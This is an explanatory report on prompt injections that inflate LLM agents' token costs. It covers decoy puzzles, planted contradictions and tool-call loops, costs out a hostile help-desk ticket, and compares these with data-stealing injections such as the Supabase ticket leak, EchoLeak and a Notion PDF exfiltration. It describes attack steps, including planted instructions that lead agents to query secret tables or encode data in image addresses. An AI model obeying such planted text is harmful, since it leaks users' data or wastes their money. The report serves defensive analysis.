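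| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Factor | Output tokens, clean | Output tokens, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 795 | 4.3 | 2,657 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 622 | 2.8 | 2,495 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 | 182 | 389 |

The abstract gives a maximum factor of 17 for coding agents, but the highest in the results is 12.7. All the agents' programs still passed their tests.

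The attack added roughly 7,900 to 8,700 tokens per agent, counting reasoning and other output together, so it affected the three agents about equally. Kumar and colleagues suggest that Claude Code is the most robust because its reasoning grew least, but its other output more than quadrupled. The agents sometimes wrote extra files to solve the decoy, and the tokens for those files don't count as reasoning.

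In the question-answering tests, the planted text was always in the context. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether a retriever would select such text. Their retriever chose five documents per question, and these included general-purpose OverThink-style decoys for 3% of questions in one collection, 42% in another and none in the third. Averaged over all questions, including those where no decoy was retrieved, output rose by a factor of at most 1.29. A decoy puzzle has little to do with the user's question, so a retriever that ranks documents by meaning will probably rank it low. An attacker who can edit an established page on the right subject has a better chance of getting the decoy retrieved.

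### Contradictions in place of puzzles

A contradiction is easier to get retrieved when it concerns the subject of the question. *CODE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind *Persistent Billable State*) uses one poisoned passage for each question. The passage makes several statements about the number the user wants and claims how many of them are true, but its own evidence supports a different count. No interpretation satisfies both, so a model that tries to reconcile them may recheck its work many times. Because the whole contradiction is in one passage, the attacker doesn't need to control two sources.

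Zhang and colleagues tested 200 numerical questions from HotpotQA and 200 from MuSiQue, a similar collection. The retriever selected the poisoned passage every time.

| Model | Reasoning tokens on HotpotQA, clean | Attacked | Factor | Factor on MuSiQue | Accuracy on HotpotQA, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 447 | 3,376 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 | 7,996 | 21 | 14 | 50% | 75% |
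| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 | 9,795 | 10 | 8.1 | 50% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 | 10,721 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 57% | 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 | 55,665 | 25 | 22 | 54% | 78% |

At $40 per million tokens, the extra reasoning would cost 12 cents per question for the number of tokens GPT-5.1 added and $2.14 for the number Qwen-Plus added. Most of the increase came from the contradiction, and rewriting the passage in styles that encourage checking added less on most models.

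Accuracy rose on every model, probably because one of the statements in the passage gives the correct answer. The attacker therefore has to predict the question and know the answer. This is hard for an arbitrary question, but in the warranty example, anyone who can edit the supplier's page can guess what readers want to know and look up the answer.

Zhang and colleagues also report higher factors, up to 43 for Qwen-Plus on HotpotQA, which they calculated by averaging the factors for individual questions. This gives a question that normally needs 100 tokens as much weight as one that needs 5,000. The factors in the table divide total tokens with the attack by total tokens without it, so they better reflect the increase in cost.

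Liu and colleagues compared contradictions with decoys. They trained a model to write both kinds of document so that the retriever would select them, and tested four models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. The contradictions multiplied GPT-5's output by 13.1 and the decoys by 4.4. The contradictions had much less effect on Qwen-turbo (2.5), Claude Sonnet 4 (2.2) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.9).

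DeepSeek-R1's reasoning grew 21-fold in one study, but its output less than doubled in the other. The studies used different questions and constructed their contradictions differently, and Liu and colleagues included failed retrievals in their average. The increase measured for a model in one experiment is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to another contradiction.

The attack was also easier to notice than the paper's abstract suggests. When GPT-5 received a contradictory document, it still answered correctly about 75% of the time, but about three quarters of its responses showed signs of manipulation.

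### Sending the agent to a harder page

*OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026) combines an induced tool call with longer reasoning. A short text, for example on a product page, leads the agent to open an attacker-controlled page. That page contains a hard problem and guidance that encourages long reasoning in later steps. Because the host keeps the page in the context, the guidance can affect every later call.

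The attack uses two pages because shop pages are cluttered and hosts often shorten them, which could cut off part of a long problem. A short text is more likely to remain whole, and the attacker can keep the second page brief enough to arrive intact.

Li and colleagues tested agents for shopping, email and operating-system tasks, with 50 tasks in each setting. These are the results for two of the models once the agent had opened the attacker's page:

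| Agent | Llama 3.1 70B, time per task | Increase in reasoning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, time per task | Increase in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 30 s → 325 s | 9.7× | 18 s → 170 s | 5.1× |
| Email | 30 s → 335 s | 9.9× | 17 s → 182 s | 5.3× |
| Operating system | 38 s → 360 s | 10.8× | 20 s → 200 s | 5.7× |

The agents completed about as many tasks correctly as before. But a shopper who waits more than five minutes instead of 30 seconds will probably notice the delay, even if the agent buys the right item.

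These figures cover only the reasoning that the agents wrote out in their visible steps, not hidden reasoning. Most of the models were also old when the study appeared. OTora is better evidence that one page can slow down a whole run than that it can raise the cost of a current model's hidden reasoning.

The chance of success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Both stages worked on 80% to 87% of tasks with full access to Llama's internals, but on only 32% to 48% with ordinary API access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In those tests, Li and colleagues tuned the text separately for each task, but an attacker who plants a page for unknown visitors can't do that. When they tuned the text on one task and reused it on 50 others, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to between 13% and 19%.

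The attack succeeded most often against the shopping agent, where a successful attack multiplied reasoning by 3.8. If the other runs used their normal amount, average reasoning across all runs would rise by only about half. Tuning the first piece of text for one shopping task cost $9.75 in API fees, so the attacker would have to reuse it many times before the victim's losses exceeded that amount.

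### Whether a puzzle or a contradiction is an instruction

OverThink's text contains an ordinary instruction to solve a problem, whereas the passages in *CODE* contain facts, or apparent facts, and the model decides what to do about them.

Because of that difference, *CODE* would not count as prompt injection under one common definition. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey that classifies injections by how attackers build them, defines prompt injection as text written to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction. The response must also break the operator's rules or depart from what the user wanted. A model treats a contradictory passage as evidence, and the user still gets the answer they asked for.

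In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an injection works by making an inappropriate action look appropriate. They reject the idea that injections are instructions hidden in data. In their example, someone emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. If that is false, the agent's mistake is to believe the claim, but an agent that ignored all such claims would also ignore genuine approvals.

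A planted contradiction fits this broader account well. If two official documents give different warranty periods, the employee would want the agent to take time to work out which one applies. That reasoning is wasted if an attacker invented the conflict, but the model can't detect this before examining it.

Models also reason at length without any command or attacker. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a question lacked information needed to answer it, even though they often identified the gap early. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Models that already tend to recheck their work may do so again when they encounter a contradiction.

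Both kinds of text can meet the four conditions for a cost-inflating injection. The distinction matters more for defence, because a filter for commands would miss the contradiction. A cap on reasoning tokens applies to both.

### What newer models change

Kumar and colleagues gave their general-purpose text to successive models and concluded that newer ones are more vulnerable. Under attack, OpenAI's o3-mini used 2,180 reasoning tokens and the later GPT-5 used 3,610. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 used 1,710, while Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900.

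The OpenAI comparison is fair in that both models used about 560 tokens on the same questions without an attack. But o1, which is older than either, used 7,150 under attack, so the trend depends on which model the comparison starts with. The Claude comparison doesn't account for how much each model reasons about questions without a decoy. If Fable 5 reasons longer about everything, the decoy didn't cause all of the increase.

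Progress alone may not solve the problem. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports that larger models were worse at resisting distracting instructions (inverse scaling). Retrieved text often contains such instructions by accident, for example in to-do notes and formatting hints. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) argues that longer reasoning gives attackers more opportunities, even when the provider hides the reasoning.

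Token use can differ more between models of similar age than between generations. Fable 5 used 2.3 times as many tokens under attack as Claude 3.7, which was released 16 months earlier. In *CODE*, Qwen-Plus used more than 16 times as many as GPT-5.1 on the same questions.

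## What a hostile support ticket can cost

An attacker can use several of these methods at once against an automated help desk. Its agent reads whatever customers send, looks things up in several places, and often decides whether it has solved the problem. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences against resource exhaustion, gives a customer-service platform as an example of a system to protect. It assumes an attacker who can alter documents, database records and error messages.

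The ticket below is hypothetical, and its assumed token counts show how the costs add up.

### One ticket from arrival to reply

Suppose a customer writes that a new router keeps losing its connection. The help desk makes four model calls:

1. The model classifies the ticket as a technical fault and requests the customer's account record, which shows the type of router.
2. It searches the company's knowledge base for the right troubleshooting page.
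3. It searches old tickets to see whether other customers have had the same fault.
4. It drafts a reply. Ordinary software checks that the draft answers the customer's question, then sends it.

A hostile ticket goes through the same stages, but its text could add work at each of them.

| Stage | How the ticket's text could add work |
|---|---|
| Classification | It describes several faults, and the agent investigates each one separately |
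| Account lookup | It refers to years of earlier orders, and the agent opens them all |
| Knowledge-base search | It names many software versions, each with its own page |
| Similar tickets | It cites old tickets, including very long ones that the attacker filed |
| Draft and check | It asks a question that no page answers, so the draft fails the check and the agent searches again |
| Reply | The attacker writes back that the advice didn't work, which reopens the case |

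The first four rows widen retrieval, and the fifth leaves a condition unmet. An honest customer with a complicated fault might write nearly the same ticket, so the help desk can't simply reject tickets that mention several problems.

Most of these methods produce one expensive run per ticket, because the attacker is writing to the help desk directly. But if the help desk keeps the hostile ticket in its archive, the agent may find it when searching for tickets similar to another customer's, and follow its references. If this adds two calls to an ordinary case, the company pays about 6 cents more at $3 per million input tokens. If the ticket turns up in 1,000 later cases, the extra calls cost about $58 without the attacker sending anything else.

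### The bill for one ticket and for a thousand

The table below applies the growth formula, *N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*, to both tickets. The price of $3 per million input tokens is also an assumption, since a help desk might well use a cheaper model than the $8 flagship models.

| | Benign ticket | Hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Starting input (*P*) | 3,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
| Each tool result (*T*) | 1,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
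| Model calls (*N*) | 4 | 30 |
| Total input | 21,000 tokens | 1,830,000 tokens |
| Cost at full price | $0.063 | $5.49 |
| Cost if repeated text is 90% cheaper | $0.027 | $0.87 |
| 1,000 tickets at full price | $63 | $5,490 |
| 1,000 tickets with the discount | $27 | $870 |

The hostile ticket costs 87 times as much as the benign one at full price and 33 times as much with the caching discount. Caching narrows the gap because it discounts only repeated text, which makes up more than 93% of the input in the hostile run and 64% in the benign run. The discounted figures leave out the charge for storing text in the cache. At 1.25 times the input price for new text, that charge would raise the hostile ticket's cost from 87 to 96 cents.

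Most of the increase comes from the extra calls. Longer tool results alone would multiply the benign ticket's input by 1.7, while 30 calls alone would multiply it by 35.

The formula assumes that the host keeps every tool result. In a study of the cost of retained tool results, Zhang and colleagues checked this on a small document-search task with a model labelled GPT-5.5. In one session, they padded only the first result, adding 400 tokens. Each of the next three calls had 404 to 407 more input tokens than in a harmless session. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the difference disappeared.

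Reopening the case can be expensive even if the agent does little new work. By its last call, the hostile run has 119,000 tokens in its context. Suppose the attacker replies and the host loads that whole history into a new run of four calls with ordinary tool results. The new run uses 485,000 input tokens and costs $1.46 at full price, 23 times as much as the original benign ticket. If the host loads only the messages between the customer and the help desk, the follow-up costs about the same as a new ticket.

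### Why the published factors differ so much

The hostile ticket multiplies resource use by 5.7 or by 610, depending on how use is measured. The table below adds the cost of output, assuming 200 tokens for each tool call, 500 for the reply, and a price of $15 per million output tokens.

| Measure | Baseline | Hostile ticket | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 1,100 (benign ticket) | 6,300 | 5.7 |
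| Model calls | 4 (benign ticket) | 30 | 7.5 |
| Input and output cost with caching | $0.043 (benign ticket) | $0.96 | 22 |
| Input cost with caching | $0.027 (benign ticket) | $0.87 | 33 |
| Input tokens | 21,000 (benign ticket) | 1,830,000 | 87 |
| Input tokens | 3,000 (hostile ticket's own first call) | 1,830,000 | 610 |

The last row compares the attack's total input with the input of its first call, not with normal use. The benign ticket has a factor of 7 by the same measure, because any run with several calls uses more input than its first call.

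The largest published factor, 14,293, is of this last kind. It comes from Mistral Large and is the highest result in Zhang and colleagues' main runs. Harmless sessions on that model had a median factor of 23.7, so the largest factor is about 600 times that median. The comparison is rough because the harmless sessions had a different task. On GPT-4o, one harmless session reached 209.

A short first call can make the factor very large without making the bill large. If the hostile ticket started with 122 input tokens instead of 3,000, its factor would rise from 610 to 14,292, almost exactly the published record of 14,293. Its cost would fall slightly, from $5.49 to $5.23. With a first call of 3,000 tokens, the record factor would mean about 43 million input tokens, or $129 at $3 per million. The most expensive session that Zhang and colleagues give a price for cost $3.40.

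The factor of 658 from Zhou and colleagues does compare an attacked run with a normal one, but it counts only output tokens. The study's malicious tool required 57,255 of them per question, which cost 86 cents at $15 per million. The hostile ticket's input costs 87 cents with caching, so an attack with a factor of 33 can cost the victim about as much as one with a factor of 658. An attacker writing a ticket would also find it hard to reproduce the larger factor, because they don't control what the help desk's tools require.

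Xu and colleagues, who developed the LoopTrap attack, report a much smaller factor of 3.57. This is the average increase in steps across eight models, whereas the other two factors are the highest results in their studies. An increase of this size would raise the benign ticket's calls from four to about 14. With tool results of normal length, the input would grow 8.5-fold and cost 54 cents at full price, or 11 cents with caching. The hostile ticket's 30 calls would therefore require an attack about twice as effective as LoopTrap's average. LoopTrap's highest result, a 25-fold increase, would produce 100 calls and a full-price bill of $23.

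### Conditions for a large loss

A loss of $5,490 is possible only if tickets are cheap to send and easy to repeat, someone other than the sender pays for the runs, and nothing stops the runs early.

An attacker can usually send tickets for free. Having a model write 1,000 different tickets of 500 tokens each costs $7.50 at $15 per million tokens. Those tickets cost the company an extra $5,427 at full price or $844 with caching, which is at least $100 for each dollar the attacker spends.

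An attacker may spend more on preparation than on sending the tickets. LoopTrap uses eight short runs to find which kinds of text affect a model, then up to 20 rounds of attack on a task. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the help desk has to pay for the extra usage whenever the attack works. Twenty runs as long as the hostile one would cost about $110 at full price, which is still small compared with the loss from 1,000 successful tickets. But the attacker would have to guess the real help desk's instructions, tools and limits to make the copy.

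Some attacks need little tuning. Zhou and colleagues also tested a handwritten version of their malicious tool, without the automated search for better wording. It still made models write about 33,000 to 71,000 tokens per question, but it was less reliable, with success rates between 50% and 89%.

A ticket that works once may not work again. In one test, Zhang and colleagues ran the same type of attack 11 times on Llama 3.3. At least six runs used no input beyond the first call, while one used more than 2,400 times the input of its first call. If one in ten hostile tickets works and the rest cost as much as benign ones, 1,000 hostile tickets cost the company $606 at full price.

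The attacker also has to avoid attention. A help desk that normally receives 200 tickets a day will notice 1,000 more. Ten extra tickets a day would be easier to miss. Over a year they would add about $19,800 at full price, or $3,100 with caching, if every one worked and the company didn't fix the weakness or block the accounts.

If the company pays a help-desk vendor a fixed price per ticket, the vendor bears the extra cost of a hostile ticket. The attack also costs the attacker money if only paying customers can open tickets, since they have to buy something first and may lose the account.

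False complaints could already waste a company's money. If a support worker costs $30 an hour, ten minutes spent on an invented fault costs $5, almost as much as the hostile ticket at full price. But an agent might process 1,000 invented faults within an hour, while human staff would face a long queue, and someone would probably investigate before the staff had answered them all.

If the host limits each run to ten model calls, the hostile ticket uses 210,000 input tokens and costs 63 cents at full price. That is still ten times the cost of the benign ticket, but 1,000 such tickets cost $630 instead of $5,490. A large loss therefore happens only if the company has set no limit or a very high one. Accidents show that some companies do run agents this way.

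### Runaway bills without an attacker

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, is the source for the $50,000 bill from a looping agent. Pogorelec's trade-press article *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) also covers the case. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a company blog post, the agent reconciled anomalies in the accounting ledger of a global financial-services provider. It came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The loop also disrupted live transactions because the agent could write to the billing databases.

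These figures average more than four calls per second, so the agent was probably making many calls at once rather than running a simple loop like the one in the ticket example. Each call cost about $3.30 on average, compared with 18 cents for the hostile ticket. At $8 per million tokens, $3.30 buys more than 400,000 tokens of input. The calls may have had very large contexts, or some of the money may have gone to paid services other than the model. Churchill describes the calls as "high-cost API calls" without giving a breakdown.

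An attacker would need about 9,100 hostile tickets at full price, or 57,000 with caching, to cause a similar loss. The accident is good evidence that an agent can spend $50,000 before anyone stops it, but not that an outsider could make it do so, since the accounts of the case don't suggest that an outsider could have corrupted the ledger. On a help desk, however, customers supply some of the data, such as serial numbers and dates. If a badly formatted serial number can set off an endless retry, an attacker could enter one deliberately, or a customer could by mistake.

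Smaller accidents are easier to find. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending in 21 open-source projects and sub-projects, mostly from public bug reports. The largest reported loss was about $2,150 for a single user, the cost of about 390 hostile tickets at full price.

Khan's full catalogue has 110 entries because it also includes requests for budget controls and replies in which developers acknowledged that such controls were missing or broken. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 entries across 12 projects. Another 11 entries involved agents delegating work to other agents. The group sizes are approximate, because two people who classified the same entries agreed only moderately. Developers acknowledged a gap in 28 entries, which supports the idea that some agents have no working spending limit.

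Khan searched for projects and bug reports that mentioned cost problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how often agents overspend. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without that filter, 12 had relevant reports, though these could include requests for a budget feature as well as actual losses. Both samples leave out commercial products whose code and bug reports are private. The $50,000 case came from a company's internal system, so large losses may be missing from public bug trackers.

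### Falling model prices

If the price per token falls by 90% and nothing else changes, the hostile ticket costs 55 cents at full price instead of $5.49. The ratio between the two tickets' costs stays at 87, but 1,000 hostile tickets cost $549. At that price, a company might reasonably decide not to put much effort into preventing the attack.

Cheap models already reduce the loss. On Claude Haiku 5.5 without caching, the benign ticket costs a fifth of a cent and the hostile one about 40 cents, and 1,000 hostile tickets cost $405. The hostile ticket costs over 190 times as much as the benign one, a higher ratio than before, because its last five calls pass the 100,000-token threshold above which this model's price rises fivefold.

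Lower prices may also lead companies to give agents longer tasks and looser limits. Zhang and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which the average request grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. Because total input grows quadratically with the number of calls, an attacker could cancel out a tenfold price cut by extending the hostile run from 30 calls to about 95, assuming no caching and a model that can hold the 379,000 tokens of the last call.

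### Why someone would do it

The sender of a hostile ticket normally gains nothing from the company's loss. Zhang and colleagues say that they don't estimate how common such attacks are or what incentives attackers have.

Criminals who want money can do better by stealing access to models than by sending hostile tickets, which use up the victim's tokens without giving the attacker that access. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), such theft has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there are underground markets for the credentials. Mandiant describes criminals who pool accounts and share costs to get around billing limits, which suggests they value cheap access to models for their own work.

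Stolen access can also cause much larger losses than hostile tickets. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 a day. An attacker would need about 18,000 successful hostile tickets to add $100,000 in costs at full price, or 118,000 with caching.

Hostile tickets may therefore be most likely to come from people who want to hurt a particular company, such as angry customers, former employees or competitors. Someone who wants to disable the help desk could also try to exhaust its quota, which might work even if the company loses little money. Extortion seems less likely to succeed, because the company could end the attack by setting a limit or temporarily turning off the agent.

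Someone who controls a tool could more plausibly profit. An operator who charges a cent per call would earn an extra 26 cents if an agent made 30 calls instead of four. Zhang and colleagues also mention LeechHijack, an attack in which a tool's results make an agent do unauthorised work. If that work is useful to the attacker, the victim pays for something the attacker would otherwise have had to buy.

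## How this differs from an injection that steals data

A support ticket that can make an agent waste money may also be able to make it hand over data, because the attacker's text reaches the agent by the same route in both cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore use "denial of wallet" to name the attacker's aim, not a separate kind of injection. But stealing data and wasting money require different things of the victim's system, so a fix for one often does nothing to prevent the other.

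### A support ticket that exposed a database

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis, an AI security company, showed that a ticket could expose the contents of a database hosted by Supabase. According to Tansive, an open-source project that later rebuilt the attack to test a defence, the researchers set up a mock help desk with one table of tickets, one of messages and one of secret access keys. A developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and connected the agent to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The attack had four steps:

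1. The attacker files a ticket that contains instructions for the agent.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the instructions and queries the table of keys.
4. The agent adds the keys to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them.

Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the researchers' explanation that the agent's database role bypassed row-level security, the rules that control which rows each user can see. Supabase disputed this in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that MCP leaves those rules in force, but acknowledged that the server had higher privileges in this case. On either account, the agent could read a table that customers couldn't.

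Supabase added that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It had begun wrapping query results in warnings not to obey commands in the data, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", so it advised developers never to connect agents to production data. Its server also has a read-only mode, which would have stopped this leak because the agent couldn't have written the keys into the ticket. Supabase still recommended that mode in 2026 but left it optional.

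An attacker who just wanted to waste money would have needed only a ticket that gave the agent a reason to run many queries, or one query that returns a very large table. The database wouldn't have to contain secrets, and the attacker wouldn't have to see the ticket again. Read-only mode wouldn't help, because the attack only requires the agent to read. Stricter row-level rules would help somewhat, since an agent that can see only one customer's rows has less to read.

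### An email that Copilot retrieved

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, disclosed a chain of flaws in Copilot called EchoLeak. The flaws let an outsider obtain confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how the attack worked. The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that matched part of it. The researchers made the email long and had it cover many workplace topics so that it would match many questions. It read like a message to the employee, and Microsoft's injection filter didn't flag it.

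Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the email's instructions led it to put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent the information out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers didn't have to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use.

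Opinions differ on how new the attack was. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls it the first known use of prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in production. Willison, in a 2025 post with the same title as Ravia's, describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks either required the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or tightly limited what the attacker could steal.

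If the attacker had only wanted to raise costs, they could have left out the image and the approved Microsoft service, because the email would only have had to reach Copilot's context. But the damage would probably have been small. If Copilot searches only once per question, the email adds its own length to the input and perhaps makes the answer longer. At $8 per million tokens, an email that adds 500 tokens to each of 1,000 questions costs $4 in total. If the employer pays a fixed price per employee, Microsoft pays that $4.

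### What the attacker needs

Simon Willison, a software developer who helped coin the term "prompt injection", has a widely used rule for judging the risk of theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three things in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data to the attacker.

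The Supabase agent had all three through a single MCP server, and Copilot had the third because its replies could contain images. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

A cost-inflating injection needs only untrusted content and work that costs money and that the content can prolong. This is usually the agent's loop of model calls, though a single call is enough for attacks that lengthen hidden reasoning. For example, an agent might answer questions from an offline archive of public manuals, some of which come from outsiders. It has no private data to leak and no way to send data out, but a planted page could still keep it searching for hours. By contrast, a chatbot that searches a mailbox once per question may be very vulnerable to data theft but do little work that an attacker could prolong.

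Willison notes that when researchers report a data theft, vendors usually block the channel that carried the data out. OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the setting limits outgoing network requests that could carry sensitive data. It doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model or affecting its answers. An injection in an uploaded file could therefore still make the model reason for longer.

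It is also less clear who should fix a cost attack. Microsoft owned Copilot and could repair it for everyone. When Zhang and colleagues privately reported that attackers could exploit retained tool results, they had to contact five organisations. The maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit closed the report, saying that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results re-enter the context. That is reasonable, but it means every host developer has to add the limit separately.

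| | Injection that steals data | Cost-inflating injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Untrusted content, private data and an outward channel | Untrusted content and paid work that it can prolong |
| When it succeeds | With one valuable leak | As extra work accumulates over calls or runs |
| What trace it leaves | An unusual query, message or web request, with little effect on the bill | High usage made up of ordinary steps |
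| Whether the victim can undo the harm | It can replace stolen keys but can't make copied information secret again | It may recover the money or wait for a quota to reset, but not regain lost time |
| Protections aimed at it | Less access to private data, read-only tools, blocked outward channels | Limits on calls, tokens and spending |
| Protections that may help against both | Filters, trained resistance to injections, human approval | The same, but often with less to detect |

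### One leak or many expensive runs

A filter that stops most attacks may be useless against theft but work quite well against waste. Suppose an attacker sends 100 hostile tickets and the filter stops each with 99% probability. There is about a 63% chance that at least one gets through, and one may be enough to steal the company's access keys. If the attacker instead wants to waste money, and each successful ticket adds about $5.43 as in the help-desk example, the filter reduces the expected loss from $543 to about $5.

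Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security because an attacker will look for the 1% that works. The argument is strong for data theft but weaker for cost if each run is limited. Without a limit, one successful ticket might set off a loop as expensive as the $50,000 accident.

A spending limit does little to stop data theft. The Supabase attack takes about three tool calls: one to list the tickets, one to read the keys and one to write the message. A help desk agent limited to ten model calls per run could still make all three, and the run would cost about as much as a normal one.

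The two attacks also leave different evidence. In the Supabase demonstration, an investigator could point to a single query for a table that had nothing to do with the ticket. In a cost attack, every query may look sensible by itself, and only the total is unusual. But the company will be billed for the extra work, even if nobody understands the charge, whereas it might never learn about a theft. The EchoLeak email, for example, got Copilot to leave that email out of the sources listed with the answer.

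Human approval is weak against both attacks because people stop reading the permission requests. In a study by Anthropic that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An even smaller share would probably refuse a request to search one more old ticket, which isn't dangerous. A long run of requests might annoy someone enough to stop the agent, but a user who has chosen to approve everything won't see them.

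Automatic checks have become much better at stopping harmful actions. Anthropic's coding agent has an auto mode that screens actions instead of asking the user about each one, and Anthropic says it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its 2026 models in this mode. The 2025 attacks on Supabase and Copilot would therefore be a poor guide to how easily someone could steal data through the newest coding agents. But it is unclear how much this progress helps against cost attacks, because a check for harmful actions is unlikely to block a harmless search.

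### "Only permitted tools were used and no data left"

After a cost attack, a company might argue that it had no security breach. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent used only tools that it had permission to use.
2. No private data reached anyone who shouldn't have it.
3. A breach requires either a forbidden action or a disclosure of private data.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first is usually true of a cost attack, but it is also true of the theft from the Supabase database. The developer had given that agent permission to read tables and write messages, and the agent did only that. Few people would say that this permission meant no breach occurred. It can't do much to excuse a cost attack either, so the argument depends on the other two premises.

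It takes some work to establish whether data left the system, because an extra query can itself carry private data. In September 2025, security researcher Abi Raghuram showed that a PDF with hidden text could make the agent in Notion, a workplace app, read a list of clients and put their details into a web search. The search tool then passed the details to an outside server. The agent's log would have recorded a file lookup and a search, both normal steps for an agent doing research.

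A second case, which Willison reported in July 2026, looks even more like a cost attack. Anthropic's Claude chatbot could open a web address only if the user had supplied it, a search had returned it, or it appeared on a page that Claude had already opened. This rule was meant to stop Claude from putting private data into an address it made up. Ayush Paul built a website with a separate link for each letter and gave Claude a pretext to spell out the user's name by following the links. He could read the name from the order of the visits, and he obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way.

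Someone looking at that run might see only a model wasting dozens of page loads on a badly designed website. Anthropic fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it had opened. This fix for data theft also removes one way to make Claude fetch an endless series of pages.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls a tool can see every request sent to it. In the warranty example, a supplier that runs its own document search could learn which products the company is considering. Even empty requests can reveal something. Costa and colleagues point out that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may be able to infer limited information from the agent's decisions, and their system doesn't prevent this. A company should therefore check what the extra queries contained and who received them before saying that no data left.

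The agent also sends everything it reads to the model provider. That is normally part of the service the company bought, so it isn't a leak, but a cost attack may make the agent send thousands of customer records it didn't need.

The third premise is the weakest if "breach" means any failure of security. One objection is that an outsider steered the company's agent. This is a good reason to call the event an attack, but steering alone isn't enough to make it one, because legitimate documents steer agents too. An attacker steers the agent into doing work that neither the company nor the user wants.

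Even strict security designs may not treat the extra searches and model calls as a violation. Costa and colleagues describe a policy that allows a "consequential" tool call only if it results entirely from trusted information. They treat model calls as inconsequential by default, and a developer might reasonably treat a read-only search the same way. An injection could then cause fifty searches and fifty model calls without breaking the policy. For the policy to cover these calls, the developer would have to classify them as consequential because they cost money.

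The other objection is that security includes availability. Security specialists traditionally try to protect the confidentiality of information, its integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and its availability to people who need it. A cost attack harms availability if it exhausts a quota or slows the agent until it is useless. Zhang and colleagues note that a spending limit can lead to this harm, because an attacker may use up the limit and interrupt the task.

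An attack that adds $500 to the bill but leaves the service running doesn't clearly harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It resembles prank calls to a company's freephone number, which most people would consider abuse but not a breach. The company pays for every minute, but anyone may call the number and the callers learn nothing secret.

The argument is therefore fairly good if the company has checked its outgoing queries and claims only that it had no data breach. It doesn't show that the company had no security incident. The company still has to remove the planted text, and the same weakness might let someone else steal data.

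### When a cost attack is a personal data breach

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines "breach" more exactly. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to that data. The European Commission's *Personal data breach* gives the same definition.

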